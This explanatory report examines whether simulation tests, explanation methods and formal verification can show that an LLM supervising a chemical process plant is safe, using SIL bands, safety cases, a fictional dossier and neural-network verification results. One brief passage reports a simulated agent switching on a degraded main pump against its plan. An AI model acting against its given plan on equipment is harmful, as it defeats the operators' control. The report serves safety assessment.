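# Can explanations and simulation tests show that a language model controlling safety-critical equipment is safe, and what should regulators require?

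## What the model controls and what a safety claim has to say

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network with billions of parameters that produces text, which can include commands to a machine, such as starting a standby pump or lowering a reactor's temperature by two degrees. Since about 2023, engineers have connected LLMs to heating systems, production lines and simulated chemical plants. By late 2026, several groups had models responding to plant faults that a control-room operator would otherwise handle. A wrong command can wreck equipment or release hazardous material, so before such a model goes into service, its developer has to convince the plant's owner, and often a regulator, that it is safe enough. The evidence developers can offer today comes mainly from simulated tests and from methods that try to explain why the model produced a given command.

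### The layers of control in a process plant

A process plant, such as a refinery or chemical plant, converts raw materials into products more or less continuously. Several layers of equipment and people keep the process within its operating limits.

The lowest layer, regulatory control, consists of fast, simple feedback loops that hold temperatures, pressures and levels steady. Each loop has a controller, a device or program that reads measurements and adjusts equipment. A temperature controller, for instance, compares the thermometer reading with its setpoint, the target temperature, and moves a steam valve by an amount that depends on the current error and the error accumulated so far. It may repeat this every second. The calculation does not depend on why the temperature has drifted.

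The supervisory layer above chooses the setpoints. Software often does part of this work. Model predictive control, for example, uses a mathematical model of the plant to coordinate many loops at once. But when something breaks, the work falls largely to the operators in the control room, who have to read the alarms, work out the cause and act before the plant shuts down. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) gives some typical cases: operators may need to start the standby when a pump fails, lower throughput when a heat exchanger deteriorates, or run the unit in a different way when a valve is faulty.

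The protection system, which the standards call a safety instrumented system, trips the plant (shuts it down automatically) when a measurement passes a hard limit. Its logic is separate from the control loops and deliberately crude. If the pressure is too high, the system closes the feed or opens a vent, whatever the cause.

Vyas and Mercangöz, at Imperial College London, built a simulated plant that has all these layers. It makes acetone from isopropanol in a heated reactor and purifies the product in a ten-tray distillation column. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms, five pumps with a standby each, and 11 protective functions that can stop it. Suppose the column's condenser, which turns vapour back into liquid, loses some of its cooling. Less vapour condenses, and the pressure at the top of the column rises. A control loop can open the cooling-water valve further, but once the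 valve is fully open, someone has to relieve the column in another way or the protection system will shut it down. In four of the scenarios with lost condenser cooling, none of the single supervisory actions that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated would have rescued the run.

The reasons for using an LLM here are mostly economic. With nobody intervening, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios in the Imperial simulation ended with the plant stopped, at a cost of $399,000 under the assumed prices. A trip is the safe outcome for the hazard in question, but it interrupts production and forces a restart, which has its own hazards. A model that prevents needless trips is therefore useful, but a benchmark that counts plant stops only partly tests whether the model is safe.

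### Four degrees of authority

An LLM can sit at several points in this arrangement, and the evidence it needs depends heavily on which.

When a model has advisory authority, it recommends actions and a human operator decides whether to take them. The model's errors can affect the plant only if the operator acts on them, so the protection depends on whether the operator has the time and information to disagree.

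With setpoint authority, the model changes setpoints within fixed limits, or switches on functions such as a standby pump, and the regulatory loops carry out the change. An LLM with this authority is an LLM supervisor. Developers usually pair it with an action validator, a conventional program that checks each proposed action and rejects those outside set limits. The validator catches an absurd setpoint more easily than one that is within range but wrong for the situation. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that an agent can identify a fault correctly and still recommend something that makes the trip happen sooner.

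A model with actuator authority moves valves, pumps and heaters itself. No feedback loop stands between its output and the equipment, so the model has to be fast and consistent as well as right. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of the field, Du and Chan (2026) note that current LLMs can give different outputs for identical prompts and are far too slow for the innermost control loops. They recommend using the LLM as a slow supervisor above a fast controller that engineers can certify as stable.

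Protection authority means that the model decides when to trip the plant. If the model fails to act, only mechanical relief valves, containment walls and distance remain. None of the projects below gives an LLM this role. The Imperial agents, for example, are not allowed to bypass the protective logic.

The same error rate has different consequences at each of these levels. A model that is wrong once in a hundred times may be a helpful adviser, but it would be a mediocre protection system at best. As a controller that issues a command every second, it would make an error every 100 seconds on average.

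### What exists by late 2026

Nearly all work on LLMs in process control is done in simulation. In the Imperial benchmark, the agents could change setpoints. With some form of validation, three of the four language models cut the number of plant stops from 18 to between 5 and 8. The fourth and smallest model did worse under some forms of validation.

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study by an overlapping team, tested LLM agents on two simulated tasks. In one, the model adapted the setpoints of a stirred reactor. In the other, it switched pumps and valves on and off in a set of four mixing tanks, and each plan went through a simulation and a rule check before execution. On the tanks, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and the older GPT-4o-mini in 51. In some of its failures, the older model included every pump and valve that the plan required, but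 it tended to switch on the main pump as well when that pump was degraded, against the plan it had received. The average run took 33 seconds with the newer model and 41 with the older one, which is acceptable for a supervisor but too slow for a control loop that corrects itself every second. If the agents find no acceptable plan in time, a conventional safety fallback takes control.

Other experiments give the model more direct control. Vyas and colleagues describe an earlier system of theirs that adjusted actuators in a temperature-control task. They also describe a 2023 experiment by Song and others in which an LLM ran a building's heating and ventilation about as well as a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward). *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) describes a compact language model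 that proposes control actions for a simulated nuclear reactor. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a feasibility test in which LLM agents sent commands to a modular production system through a digital twin, a software copy that stays synchronised with the equipment.

Language models already help control some real machinery. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (2025) describes an assistant used by staff at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California. The assistant can find the right variables among more than 230,000 in the control system, then write and run scripts. The accelerator has expensive equipment, but it is not a process plant, and the assistant starts from a request typed by a user.

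We found no case in public sources up to November 2026 of an LLM choosing actions at run time on a working process plant unit. A vendor or operator, in China for instance, may have done this without the English-language press reporting it.

The nearest case is Experion Cognition, a platform that the American automation company Honeywell (2026) announced in June after a live proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Its language model is closer to a drafter of procedures than to a controller. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) explains that a small language model turns the plant's written procedures into automated work instructions, and the plant's own experts verify each one before operators can use it. A Honeywell manager stressed that "we're not generating this on the fly at runtime", so people have time to inspect the output.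 The company also speaks of "recommendations and automated decisions" and of agents that manage abnormalities, but the agents that watch the process rely on machine learning and fixed rules. The platform does allow some automatic action, such as replacing the reading of a drifted sensor with a calculated value.

Honeywell's related Operations Assistant has advisory authority. IoT M2M Council's *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant* reports that it uses LLMs to analyse site data and advise control-room staff. In a 2025 demonstration described in Control Global's *Honeywell offers virtual angels for your shoulder* (2025), the assistant asked users to confirm the action they wanted. At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, the pilot version forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarms, according to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room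 AI*. These figures come from the companies, and without a count of false warnings they are weak evidence of reliability.

Other kinds of AI have gone further than LLMs in controlling industrial plants. At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Aramco and the Japanese firm Yokogawa have put reinforcement-learning agents in control of a unit that strips acid gas from natural gas. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that the engineers trained and tested the agents on a detailed simulator, introduced them section by section, and left the plant's interlocks intact. The German chemical company Evonik Oxeno is more cautious with the AI models it runs at Marl and Antwerp. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that operators review the operating conditions the models recommend, though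 automatic transfer to the control system is in development. These models aren't LLMs, but they show that plant owners will hand control to a learned system when it makes economic sense, so an assessor should expect proposals for LLM supervisors on real units fairly soon.

### Safety claims, integrity levels and safety cases

A usable safety claim specifies the harm, the setting in which the claim holds, how often the harm may occur, and how much confidence the evidence supports. "The system is safe" specifies none of these, so nobody can test it. A developer might instead claim, "On this reactor, with its present feedstocks and with the protection system in service, the supervisor will cause a release of toxic gas less than once in 10,000 years, and we hold this with 95% confidence." The confidence level reflects how much the developer has learned about the plant, including how often the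 harm occurs there. A system may therefore have a very low failure rate that nobody has yet tested enough to establish.

Engineers of protection systems have a standard way to express the frequency part. They call an occasion on which a system has to act correctly to prevent harm a demand, and the chance that the system then fails is its probability of failure on demand. The international standard IEC 61508, and its companion for the process industries, IEC 61511, sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that face a demand no more than once a year, which the standards call low-demand functions, the bands are these:

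| Level | Probability of failure on demand | One failure in how many demands |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The bands make risk easy to calculate. If a vessel overpressurises once in ten years and the function that should stop it fails once in a hundred demands, the accident happens about once in a thousand years. This assumes that whatever causes the overpressure does not also disable the function.

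A number in a band still needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Its sample objective treats a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The paper also puts the burden of proof on the developer, since reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Test reports and lists of good practices followed are not safety cases, because they do not explain why the results are sufficient.

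Safety cases spread through the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited the older practice of checking designs against fixed rules. Critics say that a long, orderly argument can give false assurance when hardly anyone can review it properly. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do.

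LLMs make a safety case even harder to build. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a traditional case relies on a precise specification and on components whose behaviour engineers understand. Developers of an LLM discover much of what it can do only after training it. The plant owner may also rent the model from a supplier who updates it without notice, and the safety case then no longer describes the system in use. The scope of a safety case for an LLM supervisor should therefore name the plant, the exact model version, and the instructions and measurements the model receives.

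### The dossier

The following dossier is an invented example about a fictional reactor, but each part resembles evidence that a developer could produce today.

A developer wants to install an LLM supervisor on a chemical reactor, keeping the regulatory loops and the protection system in place. About 12 times a year, the reactor enters an abnormal situation that the loops cannot correct by themselves. The developer claims that the supervisor mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these situations. To support this claim, the developer ran 300 simulated upsets, of which the supervisor passed 299.

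To find out what went wrong in the remaining one, the developer used two kinds of explanation. Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to one output. Concept attribution scores how much a human-understandable concept, found in the model's internal activity, contributed to an output. Feature attribution pointed to the reading of a valve's position and concept attribution pointed to "sticking valve", but the true cause was a change in the composition of the feed. The mistake is plausible because in both cases the controller moves the valve and the process does not respond as it should. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) reports a similar mistake in a simulated run, where a model misdiagnosed a composition disturbance as a sticking valve and the plant tripped.

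The developer concluded that the supervisor had lacked information and added a trend of the feed composition to the model's input. When the developer reran the same 300 simulations, all of them passed.

This is not yet a safety case under Buhl and colleagues' definition, because it has a claim and evidence but no argument connecting them. The claim is also incomplete because it doesn't specify the harm. "Mishandles" could mean an unnecessary trip, a ruined batch or a runaway reaction. The claim should also exclude situations like the Imperial condenser failures, in which no available action would have helped. The reactor has 12 abnormal situations a year, but the developer doesn't say what kinds the supervisor will meet in service or how often each occurs. Without this information, called an operating profile, nobody can tell whether the 300 upsets resemble the reactor's real abnormal situations.

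The frequency of 1 in 1,000 should not be compared with the SIL 3 band that begins at the same figure. That band is in the low-demand table, which does not cover a supervisor with 12 demands a year. For functions with more frequent demands, IEC 61508 counts dangerous failures per hour. One failure in 1,000 situations, at 12 situations a year, comes to 0.012 failures a year, or about 1.4 in a million hours. If every failure were dangerous, that rate would lie in the band for SIL 1, which covers 1 to 10 failures in a million hours. A SIL also carries requirements on design and development, so a failure rate alone cannot establish one. At 0.012 failures a year, the owner of one reactor should expect a mishandled situation about every 83 years, and a vendor with fifty such reactors should expect one every 20 months.

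The developer states no level of confidence and gives only two counts, 299 of 300 before the change and 300 of 300 after it.

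## What can be proved about a simple controller, and where proof stops for neural networks

The dossier relies on tests, which cover only the situations someone ran, while a proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions. Control engineers have had such proofs for simple feedback controllers since the 1930s, and in the past decade researchers have extended them to some small neural networks. Nobody has published one for an LLM that supervises a plant. A case where proof works helps explain why.

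### A temperature loop with two adjustable numbers

Suppose a conventional loop below the LLM supervisor in the dossier holds the reactor's temperature with a steam valve. Opening the valve by one percentage point eventually raises the temperature by 2 degrees, so the plant has a gain of 2. The thermometer shows no change for the first minute after the valve moves, a delay called the dead time. The temperature then covers about 63% of the gap to its new value in ten minutes, and about 63% of the remaining gap in the next ten. Engineers call this ten-minute period the time constant.

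The controller is of the proportional-integral type, the commonest in industry. With e for the error (setpoint minus measured temperature), it moves the valve from its starting position by

u = 2 × (e + (1/10) × ∫ e dt)

The 2 is the controller gain, so an error of one degree opens the valve by two points at once. The 10 is the integral time in minutes. If the error persists, the controller adds another two points every ten minutes. These two numbers describe the controller completely.

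The Laplace transform turns the equations of such a loop into algebra. In its notation, dividing by s means accumulating over time, and exp(-s) means a delay of one minute. The plant becomes 2·exp(-s)/(10s + 1) and the controller becomes 2·(10s + 1)/(10s). A signal that travels once round the loop passes through both, so the loop function is their product:

L(s) = 2·(10s + 1)/(10s) × 2·exp(-s)/(10s + 1) = 0.4·exp(-s)/s

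The term 10s + 1 cancels because the designer chose an integral time equal to the plant's time constant.

Each trip round the loop multiplies the size of a small, regular temperature wave by 0.4/ω, where ω is the wave's frequency in radians per minute. The accumulation delays the wave by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, and the dead time delays it by another ω radians. The controller also turns the wave upside down, because it acts against the error. If the two delays total 180 degrees, the wave therefore returns in step with itself. If it has not shrunk, each trip reinforces the last and the oscillation grows. The Nyquist criterion, a theorem from 1932, makes this argument exact. For this loop, the temperature settles if and only if the slowest wave that returns in step comes back smaller than it left.

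### What the margins guarantee

A wave keeps its size when ω is 0.4, which is one cycle every 15.7 minutes. At that frequency the accumulation delays the wave by 90 degrees and the dead time delays it by 23, for a total of 113. The loop becomes unstable at 180 degrees, so the phase margin is about 67 degrees. That equals about 2.9 minutes at this frequency, so the dead time could grow from 1 minute to 3.9 before the loop became unstable.

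A wave comes back in step when the dead time adds a second quarter-cycle. With a dead time of one minute, this happens to a wave that repeats every four minutes (ω = 1.57). The loop shrinks that wave to 0.4/1.57 of its size, or about a quarter. The gain would have to be multiplied by about 3.9, the gain margin, before the wave stopped shrinking.

The gain margin guarantees that the temperature settles for every plant gain between zero and about 7.8 degrees per point of valve travel, as long as the dead time and time constant are as stated. This holds whether the gain rose because of hotter steam, a larger replacement valve or a change in the feed. The delay figure gives the same guarantee for every dead time from zero to 3.9 minutes. The phase margin is more general, since it covers any extra lag of up to 67 degrees at that frequency, for example from a slow thermometer, if the lag leaves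 the size of the signal unchanged. The calculation covers every point in the range, while a thousand simulations with different gains would check only a thousand of them.

Each of these guarantees holds only if nothing else changes. If the gain rises by a factor k and the dead time is θ minutes, this loop is stable only while k × θ stays below 3.93. The loop stays stable if either the gain or the dead time doubles, but if both double, k × θ is 4 and the temperature swings more and more widely. With everything else as designed, the loop also becomes unstable if the time constant falls below about 2.2 minutes. An assessor should therefore ask which combinations of changes are plausible on the plant, and whether the developer has checked them together.

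### Processes that are only roughly linear

The calculation so far assumes a linear plant, in which twice the valve movement produces twice the temperature change. Real valves and reactions are only approximately linear.

Engineers can analyze a nonlinear valve by putting limits on its behavior. Suppose the curve of steam flow against the controller's command always stays between two straight lines through the origin, a limit called a sector bound. The circle criterion then gives a condition on the linear part of the loop that ensures stability for every curve within the sector, even one that changes over time. For the temperature loop, the condition holds if the valve's effective gain stays above some small positive number and below 2.5 times its design value. The upper limit was 3.9 times the design value when the gain was constant. It is lower here because the criterion has to cover the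 worst possible way the gain could vary.

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the other classic method in 1892. The engineer looks for a quantity V, rather like stored energy, that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If V falls along every path the system can take, the system must return to the desired state. The engineer can prove this without solving the system's equations.

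A toy model of a reactor shows how this works. Let x be the deviation from the setpoint in tens of degrees, and suppose it changes at the rate

dx/dt = -x + x³

The first term represents cooling, which pulls the temperature back. The second, x³, represents a reaction that speeds up as it gets hotter. Close to the setpoint x³ is tiny, so an engineer might drop it, leaving a linear equation that predicts recovery from a deviation of any size. But with the Lyapunov function V = x², the full equation gives dV/dt = -2x²(1 - x²), which is negative only while x is between -1 and 1. The reactor recovers from any deviation smaller than 10 degrees, but it runs away if it gets more than 10 degrees too hot. The linear equation correctly predicts recovery near the setpoint but doesn't show how far from the setpoint that prediction holds, whereas the Lyapunov function does.

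This matters more with an LLM supervisor because it moves setpoints. The temperature loop's margins hold around the operating point where engineers measured the gain, time constant and dead time. If the supervisor lowers the temperature by 20 degrees during an upset, all three may change. A developer who cites the margins of the regulatory loops should show that they hold over the whole range of setpoints the LLM may choose.

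### What such proofs leave out

A proof about a control loop is a proof about equations, and the plant can depart from them in ways that no margin covers.

If the thermometer sticks at one degree below the setpoint, the controller opens the valve by two points, then by two more every ten minutes, whatever the real temperature. A valve that started half open is fully open four hours later. The controller has followed its equation exactly, but the stability proof no longer applies because the stuck thermometer has broken the feedback loop.

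Limits on the equipment cause a similar problem, which engineers call saturation. Once a valve is fully open, a larger command has no further effect, so its effective gain falls towards zero and leaves the sector for which the circle criterion held. The controller keeps accumulating error while the valve is fully open. When the temperature recovers, the controller has to reduce that accumulated error before it closes the valve, so the temperature overshoots. Designers add logic to prevent this, which they then have to analyse too.

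The requirement itself can also be wrong. A control loop can be stable at a setpoint where the product decomposes. Stability also does not limit how far the temperature swings before it settles, and one swing may be enough to set off a hazardous reaction. Plants have separate protection systems partly for these reasons.

A simple controller can have poor margins even when the equations are right. The standard example is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which is designed for a linear plant with random disturbances and noisy measurements. The designer sets penalties for deviations and control effort, and the mathematics yields the controller with the lowest expected total penalty. One part of the controller estimates the plant's state from the measurements, and another part acts on the estimate. If the controller could measure the whole state directly, theory would guarantee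 a phase margin of at least 60 degrees and stability for any gain above half the design value.

Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that the full controller has no similar guarantee. His counterexample is a plant with two state variables, one input and one measurement. If the actuator's true gain is m times the value assumed in the design, the loop can be stable only if (m - 1) × d × f is less than 1. Here d grows with the noise the designer assumes, and f grows with the weight the designer puts on deviations. If both are 10, a gain 1% higher than assumed is enough to destabilise the plant. Increasing d and f can make the tolerable error arbitrarily small.

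Doyle concluded that designers have to check the margins of each design. They can do so in minutes because the controller is linear. An assessor therefore needs to see the margins even when a developer describes the controller as linear or optimal.

### Proof for a small neural network

A neural network is a chain of simple operations with many more adjustable numbers, or parameters, than a simple controller has. In the kind that is easiest to analyse, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The network is therefore made of many linear pieces joined at kinks, and verifying it means showing that no piece breaks the requirement.

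A simple example is a network with two neurons. Its input x is a temperature error between -1 and 1 degree, and its output y is the size of a valve movement. One neuron computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(-x), and y is their sum. The output y must never exceed 1.5.

The simplest form of bound propagation passes the range of inputs through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron can output anything from 0 to 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2. That range is too wide to prove the requirement, even though the requirement is true. The largest possible output is 1, because the two neurons are never active together, but the method doesn't track that both depend on the same x.

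Branch-and-bound fixes this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is zero or positive, the second neuron outputs zero and y is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs zero and y is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the requirement holds. Another method bounds each neuron's output with a straight line instead of a fixed range. Over the interval from -1 to 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(-x) never exceeds (1 - x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves 1, which proves the requirement without splitting.

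On larger networks the lines are seldom this exact, so the leading tools combine them with splitting. Methods that enclose the true outputs in a larger set are called abstract interpretation. If the software is correct, they never prove a false requirement, but they can fail to prove a true one. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that severe over-approximation leads to "stupid mistakes", but says the methods work well in practice. Splitting removes these mistakes, but each neuron that might be on or off doubles the number of possible cases, so 300 such neurons allow about 10⁹⁰ cases. Practical tools succeed because one good bound can rule out an enormous number of cases at once.

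### How far the proofs reach

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to give its advice. Each has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Five inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and there are five outputs, one for each possible advisory. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues specified ten properties that the networks should have and checked for them. One is that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some of the checks took days, and some never finished.

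Those checks are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property with a limit of about two minutes each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, needed only a second or two for most. The tools proved that the property holds in 139 combinations and refuted it in the other 47, about a quarter, by finding a specific input for which it fails. These failures are useful to an assessor because a test campaign could easily have missed those inputs, and the developer now knows exactly where they are.

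The competition takes place every year and gives a fair picture of the state of the art. In 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), 8 teams worked on 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner's results on six of them show how size and difficulty are related:

| Network | Parameters | What the tool had to prove | Result |
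|---|---|---|---|
| Learned Lyapunov function for a drone controller | 275 | Stability conditions hold throughout a ring of states | 68 proved, 12 refuted, of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state of a bounded region | 6 proved, 6 refuted, of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice follows a stated rule | 139 proved, 47 refuted, of 186 |
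| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | A tiny change to the pixels does not alter the label | 123 proved, of 200 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | A small change to the pixels does not alter the label | 127 proved, 33 refuted, of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | A small change to one or more pixels does not alter the label | 18 proved, of 18 |

The first two rows are the closest to process control. Finding a Lyapunov function by hand is hard for a complicated system, so researchers train one neural network to control the system and another to serve as V, then use a verifier to check that V falls. For the drone, only two tools settled all 80 problems, and the next best settled nine. The proof applies only to an approximation of the drone, a limitation that would matter on a real plant. To keep the problem manageable, its designers replaced the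 drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so somebody still has to show how closely that network follows the drone.

The VGG16 row shows that a verifier can handle a network with more than a hundred million parameters if the question is narrow enough. Each of those proofs covers only small changes to the pixels of one photograph, so it provides no assurance about any other photograph. The safety certificates in the second row are far smaller, but they cover every state the system can reach within the stated bounds, which is much closer to what a safety case needs.

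Transformers, the type of network used in LLMs, are harder to verify. The two in the table have only two or three layers, and the problem set's designers simplified them further to make verification feasible. The designers also removed the easiest images, so the result of 123 out of 200 understates the tools' overall ability. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but that claim needs independent confirmation. Most images with known counterexamples had also been removed, so a false proof could go unnoticed, and the judges penalised ACT for ten results elsewhere in the competition.

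Verifiers can also make errors, so an assessor who accepts a proof is also trusting the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues list 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its team wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, had none. Many of the algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a verdict very close to the limit can depend on the machine. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. A regulator could reasonably ask for such proofs now where a safety case depends on a proof.

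This research has covered only small language models. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, describe the verification of transformers as still at a very early stage. They tested their method on ten models that classify a text as positive or negative but do not write text themselves. One was TinyBERT, a compressed language model whose smaller published version has about 14.5 million parameters. The property was again that small changes to the input leave the classification unchanged.

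### Why the methods do not reach an LLM

Size is the most obvious obstacle. An LLM with ten billion parameters is more than 100,000 times as large as the vision transformers in the competition. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, identify GPU memory as the practical limit, because the standard tools have to fit a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds on a single GPU. They adapted techniques from the training of large models to split this data across several GPUs. Such engineering will make larger networks fit, but it does not tighten the bounds, which get looser with each layer.

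Attention, the operation by which a transformer relates each word to the others, makes the bounds looser still because it multiplies uncertain quantities by each other, whereas a ReLU layer multiplies them by fixed weights. If two such quantities, q and k, can each lie anywhere between -1 and 1, one simple upper limit for their product is q - k + 1. At q = 1 and k = -1, the product is -1 but the limit is 3. The alternative limit, k - q + 1, is exact at that point but equally loose at q = -1 and k = 1. Using both everywhere would be precise, but the number of combinations would grow exponentially from one operation to the next. Liu and colleagues blended the two limits and proved more than the earlier method on most of their tasks. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, also tightened the bounds, and their advantage grew with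 the depth of the network. This progress starts from networks of a few layers, however, and an LLM has dozens.

An LLM also produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a program draws one at random according to those probabilities, and that token becomes part of the input for the next step. A command of 50 tokens takes 50 passes through the network, and an unlikely draw early on can change everything that follows. Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness, but a slight change in a sensor reading can still change which token is most probable, and so change the rest of the command.

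The natural response is to prove a limit on the probability of a bad answer, rather than prove that none can occur. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for this and notes that earlier work on rare failures of neural networks gave estimates with no guarantee of accuracy. Such a bound would suit the dossier, because its claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 is a probability. The bound would still need a definition of "mishandles" and an operating profile, both of which the dossier lacks.

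Text input is also harder to verify than numerical input. ACAS Xu receives five numbers, and a verifier can cover a whole range of each. An LLM supervisor receives text, which may include alarm messages, operators' notes and procedures. Nearby numbers usually describe similar situations, so a single bound can cover them together, but one added word can reverse the meaning of a text, as in "valve open" and "valve not open". The number of possible inputs does not explain the difficulty by itself. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ different texts of 20 tokens, roughly as many as the on-off patterns of ACAS Xu's 300 neurons. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that no adequate mathematical model of tokens and changes in meaning exists yet, but predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with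 billions of parameters.

In one of the competition's problem sets, researchers worked around this difficulty by using a language model to turn sentences into lists of 30 numbers. They then trained a small network of about 4,000 parameters to sort the lists, for example into questions that do and don't ask whether the user is talking to a robot. For each sentence, they generated variants with the same meaning and drew the smallest box that contained all of them. The verifier had to show that the small network gave the right answer everywhere in the box. The best tools settled all 1,080 cases and refuted 662 of them, although the researchers had trained the networks specifically to pass. Some of those failures may be at points that correspond to no actual sentence. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proofs don't cover the language model that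 produced the numbers.

Even with unlimited computing power, a developer would need a formal statement of what the supervisor should do before proving that it does it. For the temperature loop, the statement is that the error dies away, and for ACAS Xu, it is a set of rules about five numbers. For the dossier's supervisor, it would have to define the right response to every abnormal situation, including combinations of faults that nobody has listed. Developers turn to an LLM largely because they cannot write that definition. They can state some partial requirements precisely, such as a maximum setpoint, but a conventional action validator can enforce those without a proof about the model.

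To get around these obstacles, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes describing transformers in terms of simpler machines whose behaviour mathematicians already understand, so that theory can predict what a given design can and cannot do. This may eventually explain whole classes of failure, but it is still far from certifying that a particular model is safe on a particular reactor.

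Control theorists have tried treating the LLM as a source of disturbance. Du and Chan split each of its decisions into the ideal value and an error, and assume that large errors have a known, low probability. If the fast control loop beneath the LLM can absorb disturbances of that size, the whole system stays near its target. They present this as a design template, not a theorem, and say the main gap in the field is the lack of Lyapunov proofs for systems that include an LLM. The template is sound if the assumed limit on the LLM's errors holds, but the developer has to establish that limit by testing.

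### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Despite these difficulties, David Dalrymple and others argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that powerful AI systems should come with safety proofs. They point out that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and argue that equally critical AI systems should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to demonstrate the safety guarantee themselves. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model.

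The temperature loop already fits this scheme. Its world model is the equation with gain, time constant and dead time, its specification is that the temperature settles, and its verifier is the Nyquist criterion. The proposal in effect extends to AI what control engineers have done for decades.

Critics doubt that the extension is possible. In a 2024 essay on the limitations of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson objected that a proof applies to a mathematical model, which for a physical system will at best be a rough approximation. The temperature loop partly answers this objection. Its model is also rough, but the margins limit how rough it may be, and engineers can measure a reactor's gain and dead time to check whether they are within those limits. In this respect, industrial processes suit proof better than the open-ended dangers, such as misuse of biology, that the debate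 is often about.

The objection is much stronger for the LLM supervisor. A regulatory loop mostly operates under normal conditions, which engineers can measure. The LLM has to act when a pump has failed, a valve is sticking or the feed has changed, so the world model would need to be accurate for the plant in each of those states. If the developer's world model had omitted changes in feed composition, a flawless proof could still have missed the failure in the dossier.

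Supporters of the proposal can reply that nobody needs to verify the language model itself, because a verifier could check each plan the model proposes against the world model before the equipment acts on it. This avoids the obstacles of size, attention and sampling, because a plan to start one pump and lower one setpoint is small, whatever produced it. The verifier still needs a sound world model and specification, and it has to finish before the plant trips. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* claims only that its lines of research could plausibly produce such guarantees. On present evidence, the dossier's developer could prove that the temperature loop is stable over a stated range of setpoints and plant conditions, and could perhaps verify simple plans. No existing method can prove that the supervisor mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000 abnormal situations.

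## What feature attribution shows about a controller

No proof covers the dossier's supervisor, so its developer turned to explanation when the supervisor failed one of the 300 simulated upsets. Feature attribution gave the highest score to a valve's position reading. The value of that finding depends on how the method calculates its scores and on the kind of controller. A single set of scores can fully describe a linear controller, but it reveals much less about an LLM, which is far from linear.

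### How the methods calculate scores

The two best-known methods, Shapley values and integrated gradients, start from a baseline, a reference input such as the plant's normal readings. They divide the difference between the actual output and the baseline output among the inputs.

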